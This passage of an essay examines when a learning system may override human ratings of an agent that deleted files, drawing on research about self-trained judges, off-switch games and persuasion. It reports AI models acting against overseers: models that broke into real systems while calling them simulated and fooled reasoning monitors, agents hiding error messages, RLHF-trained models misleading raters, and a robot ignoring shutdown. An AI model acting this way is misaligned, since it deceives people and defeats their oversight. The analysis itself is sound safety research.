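If 70 per cent of the files have a backup, the correction cuts the squared error by more than half. But deleting one of these files is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should keep them. Ana's score of −3.5 is too low, but an agent trained on it would still keep the files. Training on the learner's corrected score of +0.75 will lead the agent to delete them.

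This can happen because squared error measures distance, while the agent's choice depends on whether the score is positive or negative. When q is between 0.525 and 0.8, the correction reduces the error but reverses a correct verdict. The probability of 0.68 from pooling the log with Ana's memory is in this range, as are three of the five results in the table of disputes. A developer who only checked whether corrected scores were closer to the truth on average could therefore adopt a correction that makes the agent behave worse.

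The harm from a mistaken correction depends on which options the agent is choosing between. If it has to delete one of two files and the learner has raised both scores by the same amount, its choice won't change. The correction does harm when it raises the score for deleting above that of an option it leaves alone, such as doing nothing.

Wrongly trusting Ana also does less harm than wrongly overruling her, because under her rule there are four points to lose and only one to gain. Someone can still delete a duplicate next month, but nobody can restore a deleted file that had no copy.

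### Mistakes that point the same way

Suppose a thousand people each rate one deletion, and their scores are off by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 2 points. These errors mostly cancel, so the average is typically off by only about 0.06 points. But if the learner replaces every score with +0.75 when 70 per cent of the files have backups, the average is 1.25 points too high, and collecting more ratings won't reduce that error.

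*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) studies this difference in language models learning mathematics. A model attempted each problem 16 times. One version of the training rewarded attempts that matched the correct answer, and another rewarded attempts that matched the model's own most common answer. The most common answer is often wrong, yet other researchers had found that training on it can work almost as well as training on the correct one.

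Their explanation is that each training step adds up adjustments from many problems. A problem's own adjustment accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in how the model answers it, so a wrong label does little damage by itself. With B problems in a step, the useful part of the sum grows in proportion to B, while unrelated errors grow only in proportion to √B. Errors that point in the same direction also grow in proportion to B, so a larger batch doesn't shrink them relative to the useful part.

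To test this, they flipped up to 30 per cent of the correct labels at random, and the direction of training stayed the same. In theory, randomly flipping a share ε of the labels shrinks the expected step to (1 − 2ε) of its size without changing its direction. Flipping the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed the direction. In all five models they examined, the errors in the majority answers were about as unrelated as random rewards. However, the model trained on correct answers still ended up doing better on new problems than the one trained on self-made labels.

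A learner that relies on a log risks making the harmful kind of error. If a drive has failed and the log still lists its backups as complete, every correction for a file on that drive will be wrong in the same direction. But people can share mistakes too. When an agent hides error messages, as in the example from Lang and colleagues, everyone who reads only the log will overrate the agent's work. Even a learner that makes many scattered errors could then improve the training by removing the shared error.

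Corrections can also erase the evidence that they are wrong. Suppose that 70 per cent of the files the log lists as backed up really are, and raters check the drive for ten of them. They find seven copies, which they score +1 each, and three gaps, which they score −4 each. The average is −0.5, which is right. If the learner replaces the three low scores with +0.75 because they contradict the log, the average rises to about +0.93, and the learner loses the ratings that could have shown the log was unreliable.

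### Training the next judge

Developers often use ratings to train a model that judges later behaviour. If the learner has corrected some of those ratings, that model will learn the learner's mistakes along with people's opinions, and may then correct new ratings in the same direction. In the closest experiments, models are trained on their own answers or verdicts, without human ratings.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Training then favoured the answers it had accepted. Over two rounds, the share it accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy, measured against a hidden answer key, stayed at about 20 per cent. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by three points and the judge became no more lenient, so the rise in acceptance came from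 training on the judge's verdicts.

The wrong answers also convinced models that had played no part in the training. A panel of judges from three model families, all of which had to agree, accepted 55 per cent of them, up from 44 per cent before the training. Asking another model to approve a correction may therefore be a weak safeguard. The original judge still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the answer and compare, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to commit to its own answer first. It seems to have been deferring to the answer it was shown.

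Zhou deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by suppressing its written reasoning. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, so it must be small for accurate models. When the model used written reasoning and started at 84 per cent accuracy, the gap was only about 9 points. No such gap appeared on a test of common misconceptions, where the model was 89 per cent accurate. Today's best models would rarely get school mathematics wrong, but they can still be wrong about things they can't observe. *S3Gym* (2026) compared the scores that models gave their own steps with the rewards those steps earned. The scores were only partly reliable, and seemed less so where the reward depended on hidden workings or an opponent's strategy. A missing backup is similarly hidden from a model when the log lists it as complete.

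Training on majority answers can also go badly wrong. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) proposed using a model's own majority answer as its reward, which was expected to help as long as the majority was more accurate than a single attempt. But *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward makes the model increasingly certain of whichever answer it already favours, right or wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in all three models trained this way.

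*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 training steps, a model answered 0 to both a problem about dissolving sugar and one about a turning wheel. Its working contained the right answer to each, but all its attempts ended in 0, so they agreed and earned the full reward. This is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' findings, because their models were still making different mistakes on different problems, rather than the same mistake on all of them, as a model that answers 0 to everything does.

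A learner's confidence can also rise when its knowledge doesn't. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a small model answer 3,000 questions and trained it on its own answers, five times over. Its accuracy on a separate test barely changed, from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent, but it became more confident. On the 20 per cent of test questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80 per cent. Ana's rule is sensitive to this because approval starts at a probability of 0.8, and a more confident learner will reach that threshold more often on the same evidence.

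Sumit and colleagues traced most of the increase to training on each answer twice, and the rest to a sampling method that drops unlikely words. When they removed both, the model stopped growing more certain of the answers it generated, although they tried this combination only once. The problem therefore came from training details, which developers can change.

Other experiments went well. *J-Zero* (2026) kept updating a judge during training, and the judge's accuracy on an outside benchmark rose from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent. Most of the gain came on hard comparisons, where accuracy rose from 85.1 to 89.9 per cent. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a small model did almost as well learning from its own judgments as from those of much larger judges. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), also describes models that improved at programming and then collapsed even though their reward came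 from a reliable check, so a collapse doesn't prove that the judge was faulty.

Self-training therefore does not necessarily fail. Another survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), may be more worrying for Ana. It reports that training models on their own rewards strengthens their preference for their own output, so a learner built on the same model as the agent could judge the agent more leniently with each round of corrections.

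### Wrong models of the rater

A learner that is right about the backup can still be wrong about what Ana believes. If it overestimates her credence by five percentage points, it can conclude that she objects to deleting duplicates when she would welcome it. Researchers have studied how much damage mistakes like this do, mostly with learners that infer people's values from their actions.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that misunderstanding simulated people's irrational behaviour did much more harm than the behaviour itself. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a modest reward because she can't see a better one further away. A learner that models her as short-sighted can allow for this, but one that models her as having considered both rewards will infer that the distant one isn't much better.

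Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied learners that are mistaken about which options a person had. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never notices the cheaper, larger pack beside them. A robot that thinks she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The learner could make a similar mistake about Ana if it thought her rating form had a "not sure" button when it didn't. It would then treat her −3.5 as a considered verdict.

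Some of these mistakes do no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would make the same choice from either set of options and the robot is as likely to mistake set X for set Y as Y for X. The loss from one mistake is then offset by an equal gain from the reverse mistake. In their simulations, the median loss was zero for every type of mistake, but the worst type produced losses about ten times as large as the others. With that type, only the robot thought the best option was available, and the person's actual options and those the robot assumed each included others that were missing from the other set. At the extreme, the robot inferred the opposite of what the person wanted.

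*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a nearly correct model of a person isn't good enough for learning her values. The paper proves that when actions can vary continuously, for any data set and any model of the person, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose values the learner would get badly wrong. This person is highly contrived, however, because her behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions the learner recorded.

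They also prove a more reassuring result:

expected squared error in the inferred values ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the model is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the situations the person meets. The number c measures how sharply her behaviour distinguishes between different values. The result requires that if an action becomes less attractive as she comes to like something more, it never becomes more attractive again as that liking grows. This condition fails in a simple navigation problem.

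The inferred values became more accurate as the model of the person improved, both in simulations and in a moon-landing game with data from ten people. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad, and a learner that assumed near-perfect play misread where they were trying to land. The bound is consistent with the learner's trouble with Ana, because c can be very small when a score barely reflects the value in question, as in her case.

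A more recent paper, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026), explains why more feedback may not solve the problem. It considers a learner that has to estimate a hidden state, which may include what a user believes, and then learns values from people's comparisons. An error in the learner's model of how the state changes leads to wrong estimates of the state, which distort the values it learns. The paper's bound on the final error has separate parts for the limited number of comparisons and for the wrong model, and collecting more comparisons shrinks only the first. Likewise, a learner that overestimates Ana's credence will misjudge how she values duplicates, however many ratings like hers it collects.

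Zolnouri and Cayci also show when errors about the hidden state stay under control as the learner keeps updating. If each update adds an error of at most b and carries over at most a fraction α of the expected error from before, then after t updates the expected error is at most

b × (1 − α^t) / (1 − α)

For α = 0.5 this never exceeds 2b, and for α = 0.9 it never exceeds 10b. To guarantee that α is below 1, they assume that the hidden state depends only partly on its past. A missing backup doesn't fit this assumption, because a file without a copy today will normally have none tomorrow. Their guarantee therefore doesn't cover a learner that tracks backups over time, although such a learner might still do well.

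### Obedience and the off switch

Deferring to people may seem safest for a learner that can be wrong about both the facts and the rater. Researchers have studied deference mainly in robots and assistants that decide whether to follow an order. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. A robot that is unsure whether its action is good has a reason to wait, because the human will stop it if the action is bad.

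Suppose the agent can ask Ana before deleting a file, and she will open the drive and answer correctly. At a credence of 0.95, asking her raises the expected worth from 0.75 to 0.95, just as a program that always opened the copy first would. Asking is still better if she gives the wrong answer less than about 17 per cent of the time.

That tolerance shrinks as the agent grows more confident. At a credence of 0.999, asking is better only if she is wrong less than about 0.4 per cent of the time. AI safety researchers call the general problem fully updated deference. A system that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it thinks it has nothing left to learn from people. This is harmless if the system is right, but an agent that reached 0.999 by counting the same status page several times will stop asking when it most needs to.

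In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) formalize the trade-off with a human who knows what she wants but sometimes gives poor orders, and a robot that tries to infer her preferences from those orders. They prove that a robot with a correct model of her can do better than one that always obeys. As it learns her preferences, it comes to obey only the orders that best serve them.

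A robot that infers a human's preferences can lose its advantage over an obedient robot if its model of her is wrong. In simulations, robots that lacked some of the features the human cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Misjudging how erratic the human was did not harm a robot that chose the preferences that best fitted her orders, because this mistake scaled all the inferred values by the same factor and left their ranking unchanged.

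They also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulations, and tests whether it can find preferences that explain each order taken alone. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. This check improved the robot's results, but it wouldn't catch every omission. Suppose Ana scores a deletion at −2 because the backup lacks the file's editing history. A learner whose model leaves out editing histories can still explain her score by assigning her a credence of 0.4 that a backup exists, since 5 × 0.4 − 4 = −2. It would then treat her preference as a factual mistake and correct it.

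In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that a robot's uncertainty can't protect people if the robot is uncertain about the wrong thing. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 point, while a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the human values. One robot in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about what the human values, but it prefers the risky action either way, so nothing the human tells it can change its choice. The −50 outcome occurs in 5 per cent of cases and takes 2.5 points off the average result, making it negative.

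Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey, because the faulty robot sees no reason to. If the designers make shutdown automatic, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that ignores her, which yields an average of 0.9 points. But the loss returns if the faulty robot can bypass the point where the command takes effect. Carey thinks a shutdown button should depend on one small, carefully checked component, since its purpose is to work when the rest of the system is wrong.

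Even a learner with a good model won't always end up certain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if a person's choice would be best under either of two goals, seeing that choice can't make an assistant certain which goal she has, however reliably she chooses. Ana's low score is ambiguous in a similar way. Carey's faulty robot is dangerous because it never considers the possibility that matters.

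### When each side sees only part

These models mostly assume that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their main example, a user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has a program that will delete some files. The program works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

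| | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the best the user can do is to say no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, for an average of 1 point. They do better if the assistant runs the older program without asking and asks only about the newer one, which raises the average to 1.75. The user is perfectly rational and they both want the same thing, but an assistant that always defers is wasting what it knows. (The game doesn't let them simply tell each other what they know. If either could do that, the other could safely make the decision.)

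Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if its information is only a noisy version of the human's, and never needs to defer if the human's information is only a noisy version of its own. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make deferring less useful. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask her. If she can see the whole number, the best plan is for it sometimes to act without asking, and their average score rises from 1 to 1.33.

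Their results assume that both sides understand the game correctly and that asking carries no penalty. Extending the first example shows how much error the better plan can tolerate. If the assistant misidentifies the program with probability m, the plan earns an average of 1.75 − 2m, while always asking still earns 1, so acting alone on the older program is better as long as the assistant misidentifies fewer than 37.5 per cent of programs. The margin is wide because the assistant's mistakes break even on average, with a crash on one version and a success on the other. Ana's agent has much less room for error because her scores are lopsided.

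### Believing people against the evidence

A learner can also make the opposite mistake and keep believing what people have told it when its own evidence shows they are wrong. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined incidents in which its Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

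In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite plenty of evidence that they were real. Researchers later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its steps. It was evidently able to recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently once it had an explanation of where it was and a task to finish.

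The model's trust in its instructions was only part of the problem. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model became much more likely to mention that possibility, but its actions hardly changed. It abandoned its original plan only when the signs were conclusive. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward carrying on and that the model was reckless about the possible harm. Models graded much of the evidence for these findings, and the researchers couldn't check every judgment by hand.

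The incident also shows why a learner's explanation of its own correction is weak evidence. Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to have attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. It later withdrew this claim because it had relied on what the models said they believed. When monitors that read a model's reasoning were tested on this incident, they missed it because the reasoning persuaded them that nothing real was at stake.

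Suppose Ana tells the learner that everything on her machine is backed up and scores a deletion at +1, but the learner can see that the backup drive is empty. Both her assurance and the empty drive are evidence. If the odds were even to begin with, her assurance favours a backup 19 to 1, and the empty drive independently counts 99 to 1 against one, then the probability of a backup is about 0.16 and the score should be −3.2. This correction goes against the agent. A learner that readily raises low scores but seldom lowers high ones, even when the evidence is equally strong, may have the same bias toward excusing what the agent has done.

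## Overriding the rating, informing the rater or leaving the rating alone

A learner that disagrees with Ana about the backup can use her score, use its own, pool its evidence with hers, drop the rating from the training data, or show her the log and ask her to score the deletion again. The best choice depends largely on why she doubts the backup, which at first only she knows.

### The options for Ana's rating

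The table compares the options on the assumption that Ana's doubt comes from her memory of an outage. The pooled probability of a backup is then about 0.68, and the agent should keep files like hers.

| Option | Score | Expected squared error | What the agent learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the rating alone | −3.5 | 13.8 | Keep such files |
| Override it | +0.75 | 7.3 | Delete them |
| Pool the evidence | −0.61 | 5.5 | Keep them |
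| Drop the rating | none | none | Whatever the other ratings suggest |
| Show Ana the log, and she gives it full weight | −0.61 | 5.5 | Keep them |
| Show Ana the log, and she takes it to favour a backup only 3 to 1 | −2.75 | 10.0 | Keep them |

Overriding gets closer to the truth than leaving the rating alone, but it is the only one of the five scores that teaches the agent to do the wrong thing. If Ana has only a hunch, however, the probability of a backup is 0.95 and the agent gains an average of 0.75 points per file by deleting. Overriding then has an expected squared error of 1.19, compared with 3.0 for the pooled score and 19.25 for Ana's own score. The learner receives a rating of −3.5 in both cases, so it can't tell them apart from the rating alone.

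A learner can leave Ana's rating at −3.5 and still follow Lang and Forré's proposal to interpret it as her judgment of a file she believed was probably lost. The data set then keeps the score she gave, and anyone who learns more later can reinterpret it. The risk is that training will treat the score as her judgment of deleting duplicates. Signs of this would be the agent starting to keep unnecessary copies, or Ana giving much higher scores than the learner predicted when she opens the backup folder before rating.

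Overriding the rating takes none of Ana's time, and few alternatives are better when she has only a hunch about something the learner can look up. But its failures are slow to appear because the corrected data look fine, and the first sign of trouble may be a user trying to restore a file that isn't there.

Pooling gives the most accurate score if the learner knows how reliable each source is and how their errors are related. A technician can test this fairly easily by trying to restore 100 files on which the log and a rater's memory conflict. About 68 should be there. If 95 are there, the raters' memories added nothing to the log, perhaps because both came from the same status page. If only 10 are there, the raters had more recent information than the log contained.

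Dropping a rating can introduce more bias than any other option, even though it looks neutral. In the earlier example where raters checked ten files on the drive, replacing the three low scores raised a correct average of −0.5 to +0.93. If the learner had dropped those scores because they contradicted the log, the average would have been +1, which is worse. To be safe, a rule for dropping ratings can't depend on the score or on whether the learner disagrees with it. For instance, a developer could drop every rating from a week when the form showed people the wrong file.

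### What a second score reveals

If the learner shows Ana the log before she submits her score, the log becomes part of the evidence that her rating should answer to, as it would on Kiesewetter's account of advice. It also gives the learner a second number to compare with the first. Her rule is s = 5p − 4, so her odds that a backup exists are (s + 4) / (1 − s). If she moves from a score of s₁ to a score of s₂, the weight she gave the log is

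[(s₂ + 4) / (1 − s₂)] ÷ [(s₁ + 4) / (1 − s₁)]

A move from −3.5 to −0.61 raises her odds from 1/9 to 19/9, so she gave the log its full weight of 19 to 1. A move to −2.75 raises them only to 1/3, so she gave it a weight of 3 to 1.

In the second case, she may underrate the log. But she may also know that the backup program writes "completed" before it has finished copying. The learner would then discover, by trying to correct her evidence, that it had been overrating the log. At 3 to 1, the log alone would support a credence of 0.75 and a score of −0.25, for this file and every other file with the same entry.

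If her score moves all the way to +0.75, the formula gives the log a weight of 171 to 1, far more than the weight the learner assigns to it. If she had combined the log with a memory of an outage, her score would not have moved this far. Either her doubt was a hunch she has dropped, or she has deferred to the machine and stopped using what she remembers. If her score doesn't move at all, she may think the log is worthless, or she may dislike the deletion for some other reason.

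The learner can separate most of these cases by also asking the rater how likely she thinks a backup is, and why. A rater who puts the probability at 0.68 and still gives −3.5 is objecting to something other than the loss of the file.

Questions disturb people, but it is possible to estimate what an answer is worth. Suppose the log and Ana's memory both come from the provider's status page, and the learner can't tell which one reflects the later version. The learner's credence is 0.525, so the agent should leave the file alone and gains nothing. If Ana can say when she read the page, the credence will become either 0.95 or 0.1, with equal probability. The agent deletes the file in the first case and gains 0.75 points, so the question is worth 0.375 points on average. That may not justify bothering her about one file, but if the answer settles the matter for forty files from the same backup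 run, it is worth 15 points.

Some experimental evidence suggests that telling people about a suspected mistake improves their feedback. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, 30 people taught the card-sorting learner that sends a message when its teacher seems wrong about what it knows. For example, the message might say that the teacher seemed to want the learner to know the rule was about shape, but that it could still be about colour. Teachers chose more informative cards after these messages than after two-part messages from either of two simpler learners. They also found these messages more useful, but they felt no more confident, and the sessions weren't significantly shorter. The mistakes were about the learner's knowledge, not the thing being taught, so the experiment is only a rough guide to what would happen if someone showed Ana a log.

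### Predicting what an informed person would say

A developer with a million ratings can't go back to every rater, so the alternative is to predict how each one would react if she were informed. But there may be nothing definite to predict. According to an article in Fortune (2021), shoppers often have no clear idea how much extra they would pay for a more attractive toaster until they are deciding whether to buy it. They form the preference as they decide, partly from the reviews and options they come across. Ana may likewise have no settled view about deleting a file with one copy on a rented drive until somebody asks her.

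Political scientists have been making predictions of this kind since the 1990s, in order to estimate the "enlightened preferences" of voters who know little about politics. The method starts with a survey that records people's opinions, their social characteristics and how much they know. The researcher fits an equation such as

support = a + bK + cD + dKD

Here K is knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, D marks group membership, and the last term lets the effect of knowledge vary by group. The researcher then sets K to 1 for everyone, keeps each person's other characteristics unchanged, and calculates the predicted opinions.

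Suppose, with invented numbers, that a = 0.4, b = 0.2, c = 0.1 and d = −0.3, and that D is 1 for rural voters and 0 for urban ones. As knowledge increases, support for a policy then rises from 40 to 60 per cent among urban voters and falls from 50 to 40 per cent among rural ones. For a rural voter with K = 0.2, predicted support is 48 per cent and the method's estimate of informed support is 40 per cent. The method bases that estimate on the views of well-informed people who resemble her, without giving her any information.

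Larry Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed Votes*, applied a method like this to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed. On average, a voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the estimate for a fully informed voter of the same kind. These differences only partly cancelled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better.

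Scott Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, did the same for opinions on policy. His simulated informed public was more progressive than the real one on social questions but more conservative about the size and power of government, so the method doesn't simply move everyone toward one party.

One objection is that the researcher decides what counts as being informed. A quiz on which party controls Congress doesn't measure whether a person knows what has happened to the crime rate. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Martin Gilens (2001) showed that specific facts, such as the direction of the crime rate or the share of the budget that goes to foreign aid, had effects on people's opinions that measures of general knowledge didn't capture. The effects were largest among people who already knew the most about politics.

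The researcher also chooses the equation, so if hardly any rural voters are fully informed, the prediction for them is an extrapolation along its curve. People don't become informed at random, so informed people may differ from uninformed ones in ways the survey doesn't record.

The same problems would arise if a learner predicted Ana's informed score from the scores of raters who know a lot about backups. Many of them may be system administrators, who don't mind losing a file because most of the files they handle belong to someone else. The learner would then attribute their indifference to Ana and treat it as an effect of knowledge. The raters also wouldn't know from their general expertise whether last week's run failed. If Gilens's result applies here, expert raters might change their scores the most after seeing the log, so the learner shouldn't assume that their first scores are informed.

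Enlightened preferences are therefore open to a version of the substitution claim, with the researcher in the learner's place. The answer is also similar, since a prediction about what people would think if they knew some fact is about more than the researcher's model, and researchers can test it by telling people the fact.

### When beliefs change and attitudes do not

Many researchers have run that test, and the results are mixed. Gilens told a random selection of Americans that crime had been falling or that foreign aid was a tiny part of the budget, and their views on the related policies shifted. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) gave people facts about income inequality in the United States. The facts greatly changed how serious a problem people thought inequality was, but hardly changed which taxes and benefits they wanted,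 except that support for the estate tax doubled when people learned how few estates pay it.

In other experiments, correcting people's beliefs had little or no measurable effect on their related attitudes. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2020) tested corrections of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign, including claims about rising crime. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how much they liked Trump. *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments. Americans tend to overestimate the number of immigrants, but giving them the correct figure did little to change their attitudes to immigration. The paper suggests that people's attitudes may cause the exaggerated estimates,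 rather than result from them.

A correction occasionally moves a person's reaction in the wrong direction. In a 2014 trial by Nyhan and colleagues, information debunking the link between the MMR vaccine and autism made parents less likely to believe in it, but also reduced the intention to vaccinate among the parents most hostile to vaccines. This result came from one subgroup, and people usually accept factual corrections. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found none that strengthened the false belief.

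A learner that works out Ana's corrected score by putting a new credence into her rule assumes that her reaction follows the facts. In her case this is true by stipulation, since the rule describes her completely. For real raters it is a hypothesis. Suppose 100 people each score a deletion at −3.5, and that 60 of them are like Ana while 40 dislike all deletions equally. If every file has a copy, the 60 would score the deletions at +1 after learning this, and the others would stay at −3.5. The average informed score is then

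0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−3.5) = −0.8

A learner that treated all 100 as if they were Ana, and was certain of the copies, would give an average of +1. Although it would be right about every file, its average would be 1.8 points too high and have the wrong sign.

It is harder to say what a learner should conclude when someone accepts a fact but keeps her attitude. The fact may never have mattered to her. Or it may matter, but her feelings will take a week to change, or she is defending a first reaction that she would give up if she thought about it. If the learner corrects her attitude anyway, on the grounds that it should have changed, it relies on its own view of how much the fact should matter to her. That is a view about her values, and Ana is usually the better judge of those.

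Political attitudes probably give too pessimistic a picture of ratings of an agent's work. Someone's opinion of a candidate depends on many things besides one claim about crime, often including loyalty. Whether a file still exists bears much more directly on whether deleting it did any harm. The estate tax result is the closest parallel, because the fact was about who would pay the tax that people were judging. Informed reactions are presumably easiest to predict when the score depends on little besides the disputed fact.

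The learner can check this guess by showing the log to a random sample of raters and comparing their new scores with its predictions. If it predicted −0.61 and the raters' scores settle around −2.75, it should scale down its corrections or find out what the raters know about the log.

### Helping raters without steering them

Asking again works only if people judge better with help than without it, and the form of the help seems to matter a great deal. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking whether AI-written statements were true. But people relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and other evidence. This favours showing Ana the log entry over telling her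 that the learner is 95 per cent sure.

Another approach is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about Covid-19 and climate change. People who heard a debate judged more accurately than people who consulted a single AI adviser, by 4 to 10 per cent depending on the topic. The sceptics also improved, though by less. A debate makes sense for Ana's file if one side has an incentive to bring up the outage that the other would leave out.

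People are also easily misled. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to talk them into an answer. Claude was more persuasive than the humans. It raised people's accuracy when it argued for correct answers and lowered it when it argued for incorrect ones. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model was about as good at strengthening the belief as at weakening it. Instructing it to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, and a later conversation that corrected the claims undid the effect.

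Both experiments used models much weaker than today's, so the risk of persuasion has probably grown. Instructing the learner to be accurate is an easy precaution, but the learner can still mislead Ana without saying anything false. Suppose she has no evidence of her own and starts from even odds. The learner has the log, which favours a backup 19 to 1, and a disk warning, which independently counts 9 to 1 against one. If it shows her both, she will reach −0.61, but if it shows her only the log, she will reach +0.75 and approve.

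A learner could come to do this through training, without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval and gave people a few minutes to judge their answers. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 per cent on questions about a long text and by 18 per cent on programming problems. If a developer trains a learner on Ana's second score, the training rewards it for choosing whatever evidence raises that score. The same is true of the agent that deleted the file, so it shouldn't choose what she sees.

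Persuasion is also the hardest failure to notice, because Ana's agreement looks like success. A developer could test for it by showing some raters a log entry that a technician knows is false, in a case where the raters have good evidence against it, and telling them afterwards. If they nearly always defer to the entry, their second scores are mostly a copy of the log, and the developer is recording an override as human feedback.

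### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Developers have published guidance on what a model should do when it thinks a person is mistaken. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on October 29, 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

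The Spec rejects reading this as permission to override people for their own good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so substitutes its own judgment. The Spec also criticises the opposite extreme, a model that follows instructions only literally or aims for immediate approval. It asks the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. For example, the model can tell someone that she might regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

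The Spec is about how a model should treat the people it works for, and a developer processing ratings is in a somewhat different position. If the same principle applies, the learner may predict that Ana would approve of the deletion after seeing the log, and may show her the log for that reason, but it shouldn't record +0.75 as her rating. It could still store +0.75 as its own estimate of the deletion's value, if the data set labels it as the learner's estimate.

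The general reason OpenAI gives for this caution is that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained its models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This reason applies much more strongly to disputes about values than to factual disputes, such as whether a file is on a drive.

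The Spec doesn't require the model to agree with people either. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume she wants it based on its guess about what she would like to hear. So a learner shouldn't tell Ana that her file is lost just because she seems to expect that answer.

Under another new OpenAI rule, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if someone describes the task as a simulation. In the security incidents Anthropic investigated, the people giving the instructions wrongly said the systems were simulated. A model following this rule doesn't have to establish whether such people are right before taking care, because it acts on the assumption that is safer if they are wrong.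 When Ana says everything has a backup, an agent can likewise open the copy before it deletes the original.

Mowshowitz finds the new Spec philosophically similar to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

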